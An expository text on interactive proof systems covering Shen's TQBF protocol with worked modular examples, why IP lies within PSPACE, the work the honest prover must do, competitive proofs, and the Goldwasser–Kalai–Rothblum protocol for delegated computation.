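### The protocol, one operator at a time

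Let $g$ be the polynomial for the formula without its quantifiers. With linearizations inserted, the value that the prover has to defend is

$$\forall x_1\,L_1\;\; \exists x_2\,L_1L_2\;\; \forall x_3\,L_1L_2L_3\;\cdots\; Q x_n\,L_1L_2\cdots L_n\;\; g,$$

where $L_i$ linearizes $x_i$ and $Q$ is the last quantifier. The definition works from right to left: it linearizes all $n$ variables of $g$, removes $x_n$, linearizes the $n-1$ variables that remain, and so on until a number is left.

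The protocol goes from left to right and strips one operator per round. At the start of a round there is a claimed value $v$ for the remaining expression, at a point that assigns a field element $r_j$ to each variable still free in it. In the first round $v = 1$ and no variable is free. If the first remaining operator acts on $x_i$, the round goes as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $s(X)$ and claims that it equals everything to the right of this operator, with $X$ in place of $x_i$ and the current values in place of the other free variables.
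2. The verifier rejects if the degree of $s$ is too high. It also rejects unless $s(0)\,s(1) = v$ for $\forall$, $1-(1-s(0))(1-s(1)) = v$ for $\exists$, or $(1-r_i)\,s(0) + r_i\,s(1) = v$ for $L_i$.
3. The verifier draws a new random value for $r_i$ and sends it to the prover. The new claim is $s(r_i)$.

When no operator is left, the verifier computes $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ itself and compares it with the last claim. It draws a value for $x_1$ up to $n+1$ times, once for the quantifier and once for each $L_1$. The prover must not know where the verifier will test a polynomial before sending it, so the verifier replaces the old value of $x_1$ with a new one after each linearization check on $x_1$.

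The linearizations keep the messages short. Suppose the formula has $m$ clauses of three parts each:

| Operators | Number of rounds | Highest degree of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | $n$ | 1 |
| Linearizations before the last quantifier | $n(n-1)/2$ | 2 |
| Linearizations after the last quantifier | $n$ | $3m$ |

Every quantifier acts on a polynomial that the operators to its right have just linearized, so $s$ has degree 1 in that quantifier's round. The quantifier may raise the degree in each of the other variables to 2, and the linearizations to its left reduce it to 1 again before the next quantifier acts. Only the innermost linearizations act on $g$ itself, whose degree can be as high as $3m$.

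The total is $n(n+3)/2$ rounds. As in sum-check, a false claim that passes the check in a given round becomes true with probability at most the degree limit for $s$ divided by $p$. Adding up the table gives

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false formula}] \;\le\; \frac{n + n(n-1) + 3mn}{p} \;=\; \frac{n^2+3mn}{p}.$$

For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds. If the verifier again sets a separate degree limit for each variable, the last $n$ degrees add up to at most 1,200, and the bound improves to $11{,}200/p$. With $p = 2^{61}-1$, the bound is less than one in $10^{14}$, and the prover sends about 125 kilobytes.

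Liu (2026), in *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems*, describes a variant in which no message has a degree above 2. It treats the connectives as moves in the game too. Each "or" gets a new variable $z$ with $\exists$, each "and" gets one with $\forall$, and the value of $z$ selects one of the two parts. If $a$ and $b$ are the polynomials for the parts, the connective becomes $(1-z)\,a + z\,b$. The formula $(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge \neg x_3$ turns into

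$$\forall z_1 \exists z_2\;\; (1-z_1)\big((1-z_2)\,x_1+z_2\,x_2\big) + z_1(1-x_3),$$

in which no variable is ever multiplied by itself. The price is an extra variable for every connective. The formula with 400 clauses would need more than 840,000 rounds. On the other hand, a field of $2^{23}$ elements, about 8 million, is enough to keep the error below $1/4$, and repetition can reduce that further.

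### A true claim and a false one

The claim that the defender can always disconnect the machine that the attacker took over was $\forall x\,\exists y\,(x = y)$. Its multilinear polynomial is

$$g(x,y) = 1-x-y+2xy,$$

which is 1 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other two 0/1 points. Since $g$ already has degree 1 in both variables, the innermost linearizations would change nothing, and three operators remain: $\forall x$, $L_x$ and $\exists y$.

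Working from the right, $g(x,0) = 1-x$ and $g(x,1) = x$, so removing $y$ gives

$$h(x) = 1-(1-(1-x))(1-x) = 1-x(1-x) = 1-x+x^2.$$

Both $h(0)$ and $h(1)$ are 1, so linearization turns $h$ into the constant 1. Removing $x$ gives $1 \cdot 1 = 1$, and the claim is true.

In a run modulo 17, the honest prover first sends the constant polynomial 1. This polynomial passes the "for all" check because $1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The verifier then draws $x = 5$, and the claimed value stays at 1 because the polynomial is constant.

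The next operator is $L_x$, so the prover sends $h(X) = 1-X+X^2$. The verifier checks that $(1-5)\,h(0) + 5\,h(1) = -4+5 = 1$ and draws a new value, $x = 3$, so the claim becomes $h(3) = 7$. For the last operator, $\exists y$, the prover sends $g(3,Y) = -2+5Y$, which is $-2$ at 0 and 3 at 1. The verifier checks that $1-(1+2)(1-3) = 7$ and draws $y = 4$, so the last claim is $g(3,4) = -2+20 = 18$, which is 1 modulo 17. The verifier then computes $g(3,4) = 1-3-4+24 = 18$ itself and accepts.

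With the quantifiers swapped, the claim is that a single $y$, chosen before $x$, works for both values of $x$. Removing $x$ first gives $g(0,y)\,g(1,y) = (1-y)\,y = y-y^2$. This is 0 at both $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, so its linearization is the constant 0, and the whole formula has value $1-(1-0)(1-0) = 0$.

A cheating prover who claims the value 1 can't send the correct first polynomial, which is 0. It could try the following:

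| Operator | Correct polynomial | Polynomial sent | Check | Random point | Correct value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\exists y$ | $0$ | $Y$ | $1-(1-0)(1-1)=1$ | $y=5$ | 0 | 5 |
| $L_y$ | $Y-Y^2$ | $2Y-Y^2$ | $(1-5)\cdot 0+5\cdot 1=5$ | $y=3$ | 11 | 14 |
| $\forall x$ | $-2+5X$ | $1-4X$ | $1\cdot(-3)=14$ | $x=4$ | 1 | 2 |

The verifier computes $g(4,3) = 1$, not 2, and rejects. The three messages have degree at most 1, 2 and 1, so no prover strategy can convince the verifier of this false claim with probability above $4/17$.

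A prover can also use the protocol to show that a claim with alternating quantifiers is false. Negating a formula swaps its quantifiers, so "not every attack has a response" becomes "there is an attack that every response fails to contain", and the prover runs the protocol on that formula. NP witnesses, by contrast, exist only for "yes" answers.

### Checking a computation directly

Every PSPACE problem translates into TQBF, so the protocol gives every PSPACE problem an interactive proof. The verifier can also skip the translation and check the run of a machine with polynomial memory. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Basic Course on Computational Complexity*, present a proof of this kind. They describe the complete state of the machine at one moment by $\ell$ bits, and let $P_i(\alpha,\beta)$ be 1 if the machine gets from state $\alpha$ to state $\beta$ in exactly $2^i$ steps and 0 if it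 does not. A longer run consists of two halves that meet at some midpoint $\gamma$:

$$P_{i+1}(\alpha,\beta) \;=\; \sum_{\gamma\in\{0,1\}^\ell} P_i(\alpha,\gamma)\,P_i(\gamma,\beta).$$

The machine is deterministic, so at most one midpoint contributes to the sum, which is again 0 or 1. The variables of $\alpha$ appear only in the first factor and those of $\beta$ only in the second. Their degrees therefore don't grow from one level to the next, and the protocol needs no linearization.

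The prover begins by claiming that the machine gets from its starting state to its accepting state in $2^\ell$ steps. Sum-check over the $\ell$ bits of $\gamma$ reduces this to a claim about the product of two values of $P_{\ell-1}$. To reduce this to a claim about one value, the verifier asks for $P_{\ell-1}$ along the straight line through the two points, checks that the values at those points have the claimed product, and continues at a random point of the line. Each level halves the length of the run. After about $\ell^2$ rounds, only a single step of the machine is left, which the verifier can check without the prover.

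Barrington and Maciel treat the polynomial along the line as linear and so put the error of a merging step at $1/p$, which is too low. Each of the $2\ell$ variables is linear along the line, and a product of all of them has degree $2\ell$, so the error can be as large as $2\ell/p$. The version in Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation* (2007) allows for higher degrees, which only requires a larger field.

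### Why interactive proofs reach no further than PSPACE

The other half of the theorem, that a machine with polynomial memory can decide any problem that has an interactive proof, was known before Shamir's protocol. Mittmann traces it to Papadimitriou's work on games against nature.

Fix a verifier and an input, and picture all the conversations they allow as a tree. Each node stands for the messages exchanged so far, and its branches are the possible next messages. By the theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser, one may assume that the verifier's messages are simply its coin tosses. The nodes get values from the bottom up:

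- An end point is worth 1 if the verifier accepts there and 0 if it rejects.
- Where the prover speaks next, the value is the maximum over the branches, because the best prover picks the best message.
- Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average over the branches, because its coins are random.

The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. In the notation of Rutgers University, with random messages $r_1, r_3, \dots$ and replies $a_2, a_4, \dots$, it is

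$$\mathop{\mathrm{E}}_{r_1}\,\max_{a_2}\,\mathop{\mathrm{E}}_{r_3}\,\max_{a_4}\cdots\,\Pr[V \text{ accepts}].$$

This number is at least $2/3$ if the claim is true and at most $1/3$ if it is false, so computing the number decides the problem.

The order of the operations matters here as much as the order of quantifiers. Suppose the verifier tosses one coin and accepts if the prover names the result. If the coin comes first, the maximum is 1 in both branches, so their average is 1. If the prover answers first, each answer has an average of $1/2$, so the maximum is $1/2$.

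The tree is exponentially large, but a machine can work through it one branch at a time, as the recursive algorithm for TQBF does. It stores only the path from the root to the current node, with a running maximum or total at each level. The path has polynomially many messages of polynomial length. If the verifier tosses $R$ coins in total, every value in the tree is a multiple of $2^{-R}$, so about $R$ bits are enough to store it exactly. Unlike the protocol for TQBF, this argument also holds when all parties can query the same oracle.

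The same procedure finds the messages of an optimal prover. At each of the prover's turns, it computes the value of every branch and picks a message with the highest value. An optimal prover therefore needs only polynomial memory in any interactive proof. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) stated the theorem by saying that the proofs one can verify in polynomial time are "exactly those proofs that can be generated with polynomial space". This limit applies only to memory, and the honest prover in the TQBF protocol, as *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) describes it, works from a truth table of the formula and takes exponential time.

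Together, the two halves show that any interactive proof, even one with secret coins and a verifier that sometimes rejects true claims, can be replaced by one for the same problem that uses only public coins and always accepts true claims. The tree argument shows that the problem is in PSPACE, a translation turns each instance into a quantified formula, and the protocol for TQBF is then run on that formula. The new prover may have to do much more work than the original one.

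### Why constantly many rounds are not expected to suffice

The verifier can't safely avoid thousands of rounds by sending all its random numbers at the start and receiving all the polynomials in one reply, because a prover who sees the numbers first can fit its polynomials to them, as with $11-X$ in sum-check.

No classical protocol is likely to use far fewer rounds. If TQBF had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, Babai's compression to two messages would let one rewrite any quantified formula in polynomial time with a single block of each quantifier, however many alternations it started with. All of PSPACE, including the polynomial hierarchy, would then collapse to the hierarchy's second level. Nobody has proved that this can't happen, so the need for many rounds rests on a conjecture, though a widely held one.

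Interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds do help a verifier that can run for exponential time. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, constructed a three-message proof for quantified formulas with $n$ variables in which the verifier takes about $2^{2n/3}$ time, compared with $2^n$ for exhaustive search. For $n = 100$, this reduces the work from about $10^{30}$ steps to about $10^{20}$.

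The obstacle disappears if the two parties can exchange quantum states. In *PSPACE has 2-round quantum interactive proof systems* (Watrous, 1999), the prover sends a superposition of all sequences of random numbers, each with its corresponding replies. The verifier checks the replies, picks a random position in the sequence, and returns the replies from that position on so that the prover can undo the computation that produced them. If the prover looked ahead, so that earlier replies depended on later random numbers, the two are entangled, and a measurement is likely to reveal this. The protocol uses three messages, which Liu has since reduced to two, one from the verifier and one from the prover.

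## How much work the honest prover must do

For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the verifier reads about 16 kilobytes in sum-check and 125 kilobytes in Shen's protocol. The honest prover has to do far more work to produce them. In round $i$ of sum-check, every value of the polynomial $s_i$ is a sum over the $2^{n-i}$ assignments to the variables that are still open. Since $d+1$ values determine a polynomial of degree $d$, the prover in Goldreich (2017), *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, evaluates $g$ at $(d+1)\cdot 2^{n-i}$ points and interpolates. Over all rounds this comes to

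$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d+1)\,2^{n-i} \;=\; (d+1)(2^n-1)$$

evaluations, slightly more than half of them in the first round. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives a bound that is larger by a factor of $n$, because it charges every round for about $2^n$ terms. The extra factor is unnecessary, since the number of terms falls geometrically, as Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, points out.

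Each evaluation of $g$ takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula. If $g$ has degree 1 in every variable, the prover can avoid most of this work by keeping a table, which starts with the $2^n$ values of $g$ on 0/1 inputs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the entries for two inputs that differ only in $x_1$, which is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The value at $x_1 = r$ is then $a + (b-a)\,r$. After the verifier draws $r_1$, the prover replaces each such pair with its value at $r = r_1$, which halves the table. *zkDuel* (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, 2026) describes this folding step as part of the inner loop of sum-check programs.

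For $(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge\neg x_3$, the table lists the values at 000, 001, ..., 111 as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The half with $x_1 = 0$ sums to 1 and the other half to 2, so the first message is $X+1$, as before. With $r_1 = 5$, the table becomes 5, 0, 1, 0. Its halves sum to 5 and 1, so the second message is $5-4X$. With $r_2 = 3$, two entries remain, 10 and 0 modulo 17, and with $r_3 = 2$ they fold into 7, the value the verifier computes for $g(5,3,2)$.

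The example takes $4+2+1 = 7$ folding steps, and a table for $n$ variables takes $2^n-1$. At a billion steps per second and 8 bytes per entry, the costs are:

| Variables | Entries at the start | Memory | Time for folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8 megabytes | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | $1.1\cdot 10^{12}$ | 8.8 terabytes | 18 minutes |
| 60 | $1.2\cdot 10^{18}$ | 9.2 exabytes | 37 years |

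At 100 variables, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years. A prover without enough memory to store the values of $g$ can recompute them whenever it needs them, but that takes even longer.

If a variable occurs in several clauses, $g$ usually has a higher degree in that variable, and folding a table of $g$ would give wrong values. When $g$ is built from several multilinear polynomials, the prover can keep a table for each, evaluate every pair of entries at $D+1$ points, and combine the results, where $D$ is the degree of the round's polynomial. The heaviest case that Narang and colleagues tested has 22 tables and degree 7, so each pair position requires $22\cdot 8 = 176$ interpolated values. They use the points $0, 1, 2, \dots$, where successive values for a pair of entries $a, b$ differ by $b-a$, so additions can replace the multiplications. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended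 Version)* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of multiplications for products of many multilinear polynomials.

These improvements do not remove the factor $2^n$, but adding up $2^n$ values takes $2^n-1$ additions even without a proof. When $g$ has low degree and the prover has the table, proving the sum takes only a constant factor more work than computing it by brute force.

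The prover in Shen's protocol is in a similar position, despite the thousands of rounds. It first writes down the formula's truth table, then removes the quantifiers from right to left, producing tables of $2^{n-1}$ entries, $2^{n-2}$ entries, and so on. Together the tables have fewer than $2^{n+1}$ entries, and computing them solves the formula by exhaustive search. Each quantifier acts on a multilinear polynomial, which is determined by its table of 0/1 values, so the prover can compute its message by folding that table.

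A block of linearizations on $k$ variables works like a sum-check in which each term carries a weight. Its rounds sum over $2^{k-1}$ terms, then $2^{k-2}$, and so on, so the prover's work for the block is a constant times $2^k$. The work for all the blocks adds up to a constant times $2^n$, except that the innermost block acts on $g$ itself, so its work also depends on the degree and length of the formula.

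### What a fast prover would imply

Suppose a cleverer interactive proof for TQBF let the honest prover $P$ avoid exhaustive search and run in polynomial time. A single computer could then play both parts. Given a formula, it would run $P$ against the verifier $V$, toss $V$'s coins, and report $V$'s verdict.

If the formula is true, completeness guarantees that $V$ accepts with probability at least $2/3$. If it is false, $V$ accepts with probability at most $1/3$, because soundness holds against every prover, including $P$. A majority vote over repeated runs makes the error negligible, so the computer would decide TQBF in randomized polynomial time. This would put TQBF in BPP, the class of problems that can be decided this way. Because TQBF is PSPACE-complete, all of PSPACE would then lie in BPP. Satisfiability, counting and optimal play in Geography would all become easy, and the verifier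 could decide the formula without a prover.

Nobody has proved this impossible, but a proof system with such a prover would be much more important for what it showed about solving problems than about verifying them. The argument also applies to slower provers. If the honest prover took $2^{n/2}$ steps, the same simulation would solve quantified formulas in about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

Requiring soundness only against efficient provers, as argument systems do, does not help, because the only prover in the simulation is $P$, which is efficient. Goldreich notes that any problem with an argument system whose honest prover runs in polynomial time is also in BPP.

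The prover might instead start with extra information, as is common in cryptography. Someone who has built a puzzle around a secret solution, for example, can prove efficiently that a solution exists. Suppose that every true quantified Boolean formula had a hint of polynomial length that let the honest prover run in polynomial time. The prover could then send the hint, and the verifier could simulate the conversation by itself. A false hint would not help a cheater, because the protocol is sound against every prover strategy, including the honest program run with a false hint. Every true formula would thus have a short certificate that a randomized verifier can check, which few theorists expect.

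The argument does not rule out fast provers for special formulas. For example, let $\varphi$ require $x_i = y_i$ for each $i$ from 1 to $n$. The polynomial $g$ is a product of $n$ factors with no variables in common, so the sum over all $2^{2n}$ assignments equals the product of $n$ small sums, each equal to 2. A prover that uses this factorization can compute all its sum-check messages in polynomial time. No such shortcut works for every formula unless PSPACE lies in BPP.

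### Deciding a claim and proving it

The same simulation shows that proving a class of claims is at least as hard as deciding them, up to randomness and the verifier's own work. The converse question is whether someone who can decide the claims can also prove them. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, call an interactive proof for a problem $L$ competitive if its honest prover runs in randomized polynomial time with access to an oracle that decides membership in $L$.

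For satisfiability, the oracle is enough for the prover to find a satisfying assignment. The prover sets $x_1 = 0$ and asks whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If it is, the prover keeps that value, and otherwise it sets $x_1 = 1$. It repeats this for each remaining variable, and after $n$ questions it has an assignment to send.

For TQBF, being able to decide the problem is also enough for the honest prover, though for a different reason. An algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the honest prover's messages in Shen's protocol. Deciding whether a given bit of the next message is 1 is therefore a PSPACE problem, so it can be translated into a quantified formula. The prover queries the TQBF oracle on one such formula for each bit. For counting problems, too, an oracle for the problem itself is enough for the prover.

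The prover for unsatisfiability has a harder task. Take any formula $\psi$ in the variables $x_2,\dots,x_n$ and consider $x_1 \wedge \neg x_1 \wedge \psi$, which is obviously unsatisfiable. Its first sum-check message is

$$s_1(X) \;=\; X(1-X)\cdot\#\psi,$$

where $\#\psi$ is the number of assignments that satisfy $\psi$. Deciding the formula takes a glance, but the honest prover must count the solutions of $\psi$ to send the first message. It cannot send the zero polynomial instead. That would pass the first check, because $0 + 0 = 0$, but if $\#\psi$ is not 0, the prover would almost certainly have a false claim to defend from the second round on.

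A prover that could run sum-check on unsatisfiable formulas with only a satisfiability oracle could also solve counting problems with that oracle. By Toda's theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. Another protocol for unsatisfiability might require less of its prover. But according to Bellare and Goldwasser, every interactive proof known in 1992 for a coNP-complete problem required a prover that could do more than decide the problem, and the least powerful of these provers needed answers to counting questions.

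Squares in modular arithmetic show the same gap on a smaller scale. The 1985 test for non-squares is competitive, because its prover only has to tell squares from non-squares. To prove that $y$ is a square modulo $m$, the obvious evidence is a square root or the prime factors of $m$, and every proof Bellare and Goldwasser knew for arbitrary $m$ required the ability to factor. Nobody knew whether an oracle for recognizing squares makes factoring easy. If $m$ has only a fixed number of prime factors, the prover needs only the oracle.

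They also gave evidence that interaction can't always close the gap. They showed that if some problem has witnesses that an algorithm can check in double-exponential time ($2^{c2^n}$ for a constant $c$), but no randomized algorithm can solve the problem in double-exponential time, then some problem in NP has no competitive interactive proof.

Such enormous running times come in because the argument uses padding. It starts with a problem of this kind and lengthens each input $x$ with meaningless symbols to about $2^{c2^{|x|}}$ characters, where $|x|$ is the original length. Checking a witness takes time polynomial in the new length $N$, so the padded problem is in NP. But only about $\log N$ meaningful inputs have comparable length, so there are only polynomially many combinations of oracle answers about them. An algorithm can try every combination, running the supposed prover against the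 verifier each time. With enough repetitions, soundness prevents a wrong combination from making a false claim look true. A competitive proof would therefore yield a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for the padded problem, contrary to the assumption.

The theorem's hard problem is artificial. It cannot be NP-complete, because a prover can always use an oracle for an NP-complete problem to find a witness. Bellare and Goldwasser proposed squares as a natural candidate for a problem in NP without a competitive proof, but they did not prove that it lacks one.

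### Why skill at the game is not enough

A perfect player of the game defined by a quantified formula knows which moves win that game, but may be unable to answer questions about other formulas. The prover's oracle for TQBF is much more powerful because it also answers those questions, including ones about formulas that encode the bits of a message.

The verifier asks about points that are not positions in the game at all. Let $f(c)$ be 1 if the player E wins from the position reached by the moves $c = (c_1,\dots,c_k)$, and 0 otherwise. As Cook (2022), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, writes it out, the multilinear extension of $f$ has the value

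$$\hat f(r) \;=\; \sum_{c\in\{0,1\}^k} f(c)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_ic_i+(1-r_i)(1-c_i)\big)$$

at a point $r$. If no coordinate of $r$ is 0 or 1, every position has a nonzero weight in this sum.

For the claim about disconnecting the right machine, $f$ is 1 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At the point $(3,4)$, these positions have weights $(1-3)(1-4) = 6$ and $3\cdot 4 = 12$, which sum to 18, or 1 modulo 17. A prover who wrongly believed that the defender also succeeds at $(0,1)$ would add that position's weight, $(1-3)\cdot 4 = -8$, and answer 10.

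In larger games too, if a player misjudges even one position, its table has a different multilinear extension from the correct one. The two extensions agree at a random point with probability at most $k/p$, by the bound for polynomials in one variable applied to one variable at a time. This is less than one in $10^{16}$ when $k = 40$ and $p = 2^{61}-1$. A single misjudged position among a trillion therefore makes almost every value of the extension wrong, and a prover who sends a wrong value will almost certainly fail to prove a true claim.

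A prover that can compute the right value of $\hat f$ at most random points can also solve the hardest positions. This follows from Lipton's method for permanents, which works for any polynomial of low degree. For a position $a$ and a random direction $b$, the values of $\hat f$ at $a+b, a+2b, \dots, a+(k+1)b$ determine $\hat f(a)$.

In the small example, take $a = (0,1)$ and $b = (1,3)$. The three points are $(1,4)$, $(2,7)$ and $(3,10)$, where the polynomial $1-x-y+2xy$ equals 4, 3 and 14 modulo 17. The value of a degree-2 polynomial at $t = 0$ is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives $12-9+14 = 17$, which is 0 modulo 17, so the defender loses at $(0,1)$.

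With $k = 40$, the method needs 41 values. If a program errs on fewer than one point in 123, all 41 values are correct with probability above $2/3$, and a majority vote over fresh directions makes a wrong answer very unlikely. Anyone with such a program can therefore build one that is right at every position, with modest extra computation. Theorists call this a worst-case to average-case reduction.

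Ordinary yes-or-no problems don't always have this property. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* studies reductions that replace one question with several randomly distributed ones. Such reductions exist for the complete problems of PP, a class that includes the question of whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, NP-complete problems have no such reduction in which the algorithm fixes all its questions before seeing any answer. A program that solves most satisfiability problems may thus fail on the hard ones, with no reduction of this kind to correct it. In Shen's protocol, a program that computes the honest prover's values correctly at most points can also be used to solve the hardest positions.

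### A game of 40 moves

If two players alternate for 40 moves and each move is a single bit, the complete game tree has $2^{40}$ leaves, about $1.1$ trillion. A winning strategy for E specifies one move at each of E's turns and must cover both possible moves at each of the opponent's. Since the opponent moves 20 times, only $2^{20}$ lines of play, about a million, are consistent with the strategy. Someone who has the strategy can check that it wins by following only those lines.

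The prover in Shen's protocol must consider even the positions that a winning player could ignore. In the first round, if E moves first, the prover must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 indicate whether E wins after each of the two opening moves. It must therefore work out the outcome of both moves, even though E needs only one that wins. Later, the verifier asks about random points, and at almost all of them every position carries weight in the answer, including those that no sensible player would reach.

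At a billion leaves per second, checking the strategy takes about a millisecond and going through the whole tree takes 18 minutes. With 60 moves, the times are one second and 37 years, because the number of leaves in the full tree is the square of the number in the strategy. Programs for such games usually save time by skipping the remaining moves in a position once they have found a winning one. A prover computing the sum over all positions can't take this shortcut, although special structure in a formula may provide others. Debate, in which two provers play against each other, is one way to use the players' skill directly.

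### Computations with limited time and memory

TQBF is an extreme case, because the best-known general methods for it take exponential time. Many computations that people want to check are shorter, and for those one can ask whether the honest prover's work is in proportion to the computation itself. Suppose an algorithm runs for $T$ steps with $S$ bits of memory on an input of length $n$. If logarithmic factors are left out of the verifier times for Shamir and Cook, the protocols that descend from Shamir's theorem have these costs:

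| Protocol | Verifier's time | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir | $\log T\cdot(S+n)$ | $2^{O(\log T\,\cdot\,(S+n))}$ |
| Fortnow and Lund | polynomial in $n$ and $S$ | $2^{\mathrm{poly}(S)}$ |
| Cook | $\log T\cdot S+n$ | $2^{O(S)}$ |

The first and last rows come from Cook, and the middle row comes from *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010). In Shamir's version, the prover starts from a quantified formula for the computation. The formula halves the running time about $\log T$ times, and each halving introduces new variables for a complete state of the machine. This state includes the input, so the formula has on the order of $\log T\cdot(S+n)$ variables. Exhaustive search over them gives the exponent in the table.

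The running time of Fortnow and Lund's prover depends only on the algorithm's memory $S$, but it grows as $2^{\text{poly}(S)}$. Chung and colleagues point out that this is superpolynomial in the algorithm's running time $T$ even when the algorithm uses the least possible memory, about $\log T$ bits. For example, if the polynomial is $S^2$ and $S = \log_2 T$, the prover takes $T^{\log_2 T}$ steps. For an algorithm that finishes in a million steps, that is about $2^{400}$ steps.

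Like the direct protocol of Barrington and Maciel, Cook's protocol works directly with the table of transitions between memory states and halves the run by summing over every possible midpoint. Cook leaves the input out of the memory state, so the verifier reads the input only once instead of at every halving. The prover handles tables with $2^{O(S)}$ entries. For $S = \sqrt n$ and $T = 2^{\sqrt n}$, the prover's running time is $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, compared with $2^{O(n^{1.5})}$ in Shamir's protocol. For an input of 10,000 bits, ignoring constants, the exponents are 100 and about a million.

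The verifier's time can hardly improve further. By the tree argument for interactive proofs, a verifier running for $T_V$ steps can handle only problems that an algorithm can decide with memory proportional to $T_V$. The verifier therefore can't, in general, run in much less time than $S$, though Cook leaves open whether the factor $\log T$ is necessary.

The prover's time is polynomial in $T$ only when $T$ is at least $2^{cS}$ for some constant $c > 0$, that is, when the algorithm's running time is at least exponential in its memory. The obvious algorithm for TQBF meets this condition on formulas whose length is proportional to $n$, because it takes about $2^n$ steps and uses memory proportional to $n$. For such formulas, Cook's prover meets one of the standards Goldreich lists for a relatively efficient prover, which is to run in time polynomial in the time it takes to decide the problem.

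Most everyday programs are not of this kind. A program that runs for a million steps with 1,000 bits of memory passes through at most about a million memory states, but the prover's sums range over all $2^{1000}$ possible states. The collapse argument does not justify the prover's exponential work here, because the program already runs in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time prover for it would have no surprising consequences. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed such provers for a large class of computations.

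## The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol for shallow circuits

Someone who pays for time on a distant server may want to check that it ran a program correctly without running the program again. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) designed interactive proofs for this situation in *Delegating Computation*. They changed the aim to checking a computation that the prover can perform in polynomial time and the verifier only wants to avoid repeating. Their subtitle, *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, uses J. K. Rowling's word for people without magical powers, since the honest prover no longer needs Merlin's unlimited computing power.

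One of their examples is volunteer computing. In the SETI@home project, volunteers let their computers search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and a dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains none. The organizers can send each recording to several volunteers and trust the majority, but this works only if most volunteers are honest. An interactive proof works even if the only volunteer is dishonest.

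A doubly-efficient proof is an interactive proof that meets two further conditions:

- The honest prover runs in polynomial time.
- The verifier runs in nearly linear time, which for an input of length $n$ means $n$ times some fixed power of $\log n$.

Soundness must still hold against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Since a single computer can run both the honest prover and the verifier, every problem with such a proof is in BPP, and the verifier could solve it alone in polynomial time. But that might take $n^3$ steps. For $n = 10^6$, $n^3$ is $10^{18}$, while $n \log_2 n$ is about 20 million.

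For some problems, an ordinary witness is enough. Goldreich gives the example of perfect matchings, which pair off all the points of a network along its links. The prover can find a matching in polynomial time, and the verifier can check it in linear time. The prover can also find a clique, a set of $t$ points that are all linked to each other, by trying all $n^t$ combinations, and then show it to the verifier. But nobody knows a comparably short witness for the claim that a network contains no clique of $t$ points. Interaction helps here because this is a "for all" claim, about every set of $t$ points.

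### The theorem

The result applies to circuits, which consist of gates that each combine two values, taken from the inputs or from other gates. A circuit's size $S$ is the number of gates, and its depth $D$ is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready, the computation takes $D$ steps, so depth measures parallel running time.

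Suppose a family of circuits is log-space uniform, which means that an algorithm with memory proportional to $\log S$ can print each circuit. Then, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved, every problem that these circuits decide has an interactive proof with the following costs, where $\mathrm{polylog}(S)$ stands for some fixed power of $\log S$:

| Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in $S$ |
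| Verifier's time | $(n+D)\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(S)$ |
| Verifier's memory | proportional to $\log S$ |
| Rounds and total message length | $D\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(S)$ |

The verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover, and it accepts a false claim with probability at most $1/2$, whatever the prover does. Repetition reduces this error. The full version, *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), states a looser bound on the verifier's running time, $n\cdot\mathrm{poly}(D,\log S)$. MIT's lecture notes, *GKR Protocol* (2026), keep the sum $n + D\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(S)$, up to logarithmic factors on $n$. The two bounds differ little when $D$ is small.

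The theorem is most useful when $S$ is polynomial in $n$ and $D$ is a power of $\log n$. The problems with such circuits form the class NC, which includes every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, such as deciding whether a network contains a route between two given points. The proof is doubly efficient for every problem in NC. Fortnow and Lund's protocol also covers NC, but its honest prover runs in superpolynomial time.

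### Why random spot checks fail

The MIT presentation begins with a protocol that uses no polynomials. The circuit's gates are in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the inputs in layer $D$, and each gate takes its two values from the next layer. Any circuit can be put in this form by adding gates that pass values on unchanged. The prover states the output and the values of the two gates that feed it. The verifier checks that these values are consistent with the output gate's operation, picks one of the two gates at random, and asks for the values that feed it. The verifier repeats this check at each layer, and after $D$ steps it reaches an input, whose value it knows.

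If the output is false, at least one of the two values below it must also be false, and so on down to the inputs. But a cheating prover can make only one of the two false each time, so a verifier that follows only one has to guess right at every layer. It then catches the prover with probability only $2^{-D}$, or about one in a million for 20 layers. Jin (2024) points out in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* that if the verifier follows both values instead, the number of values doubles with every layer.

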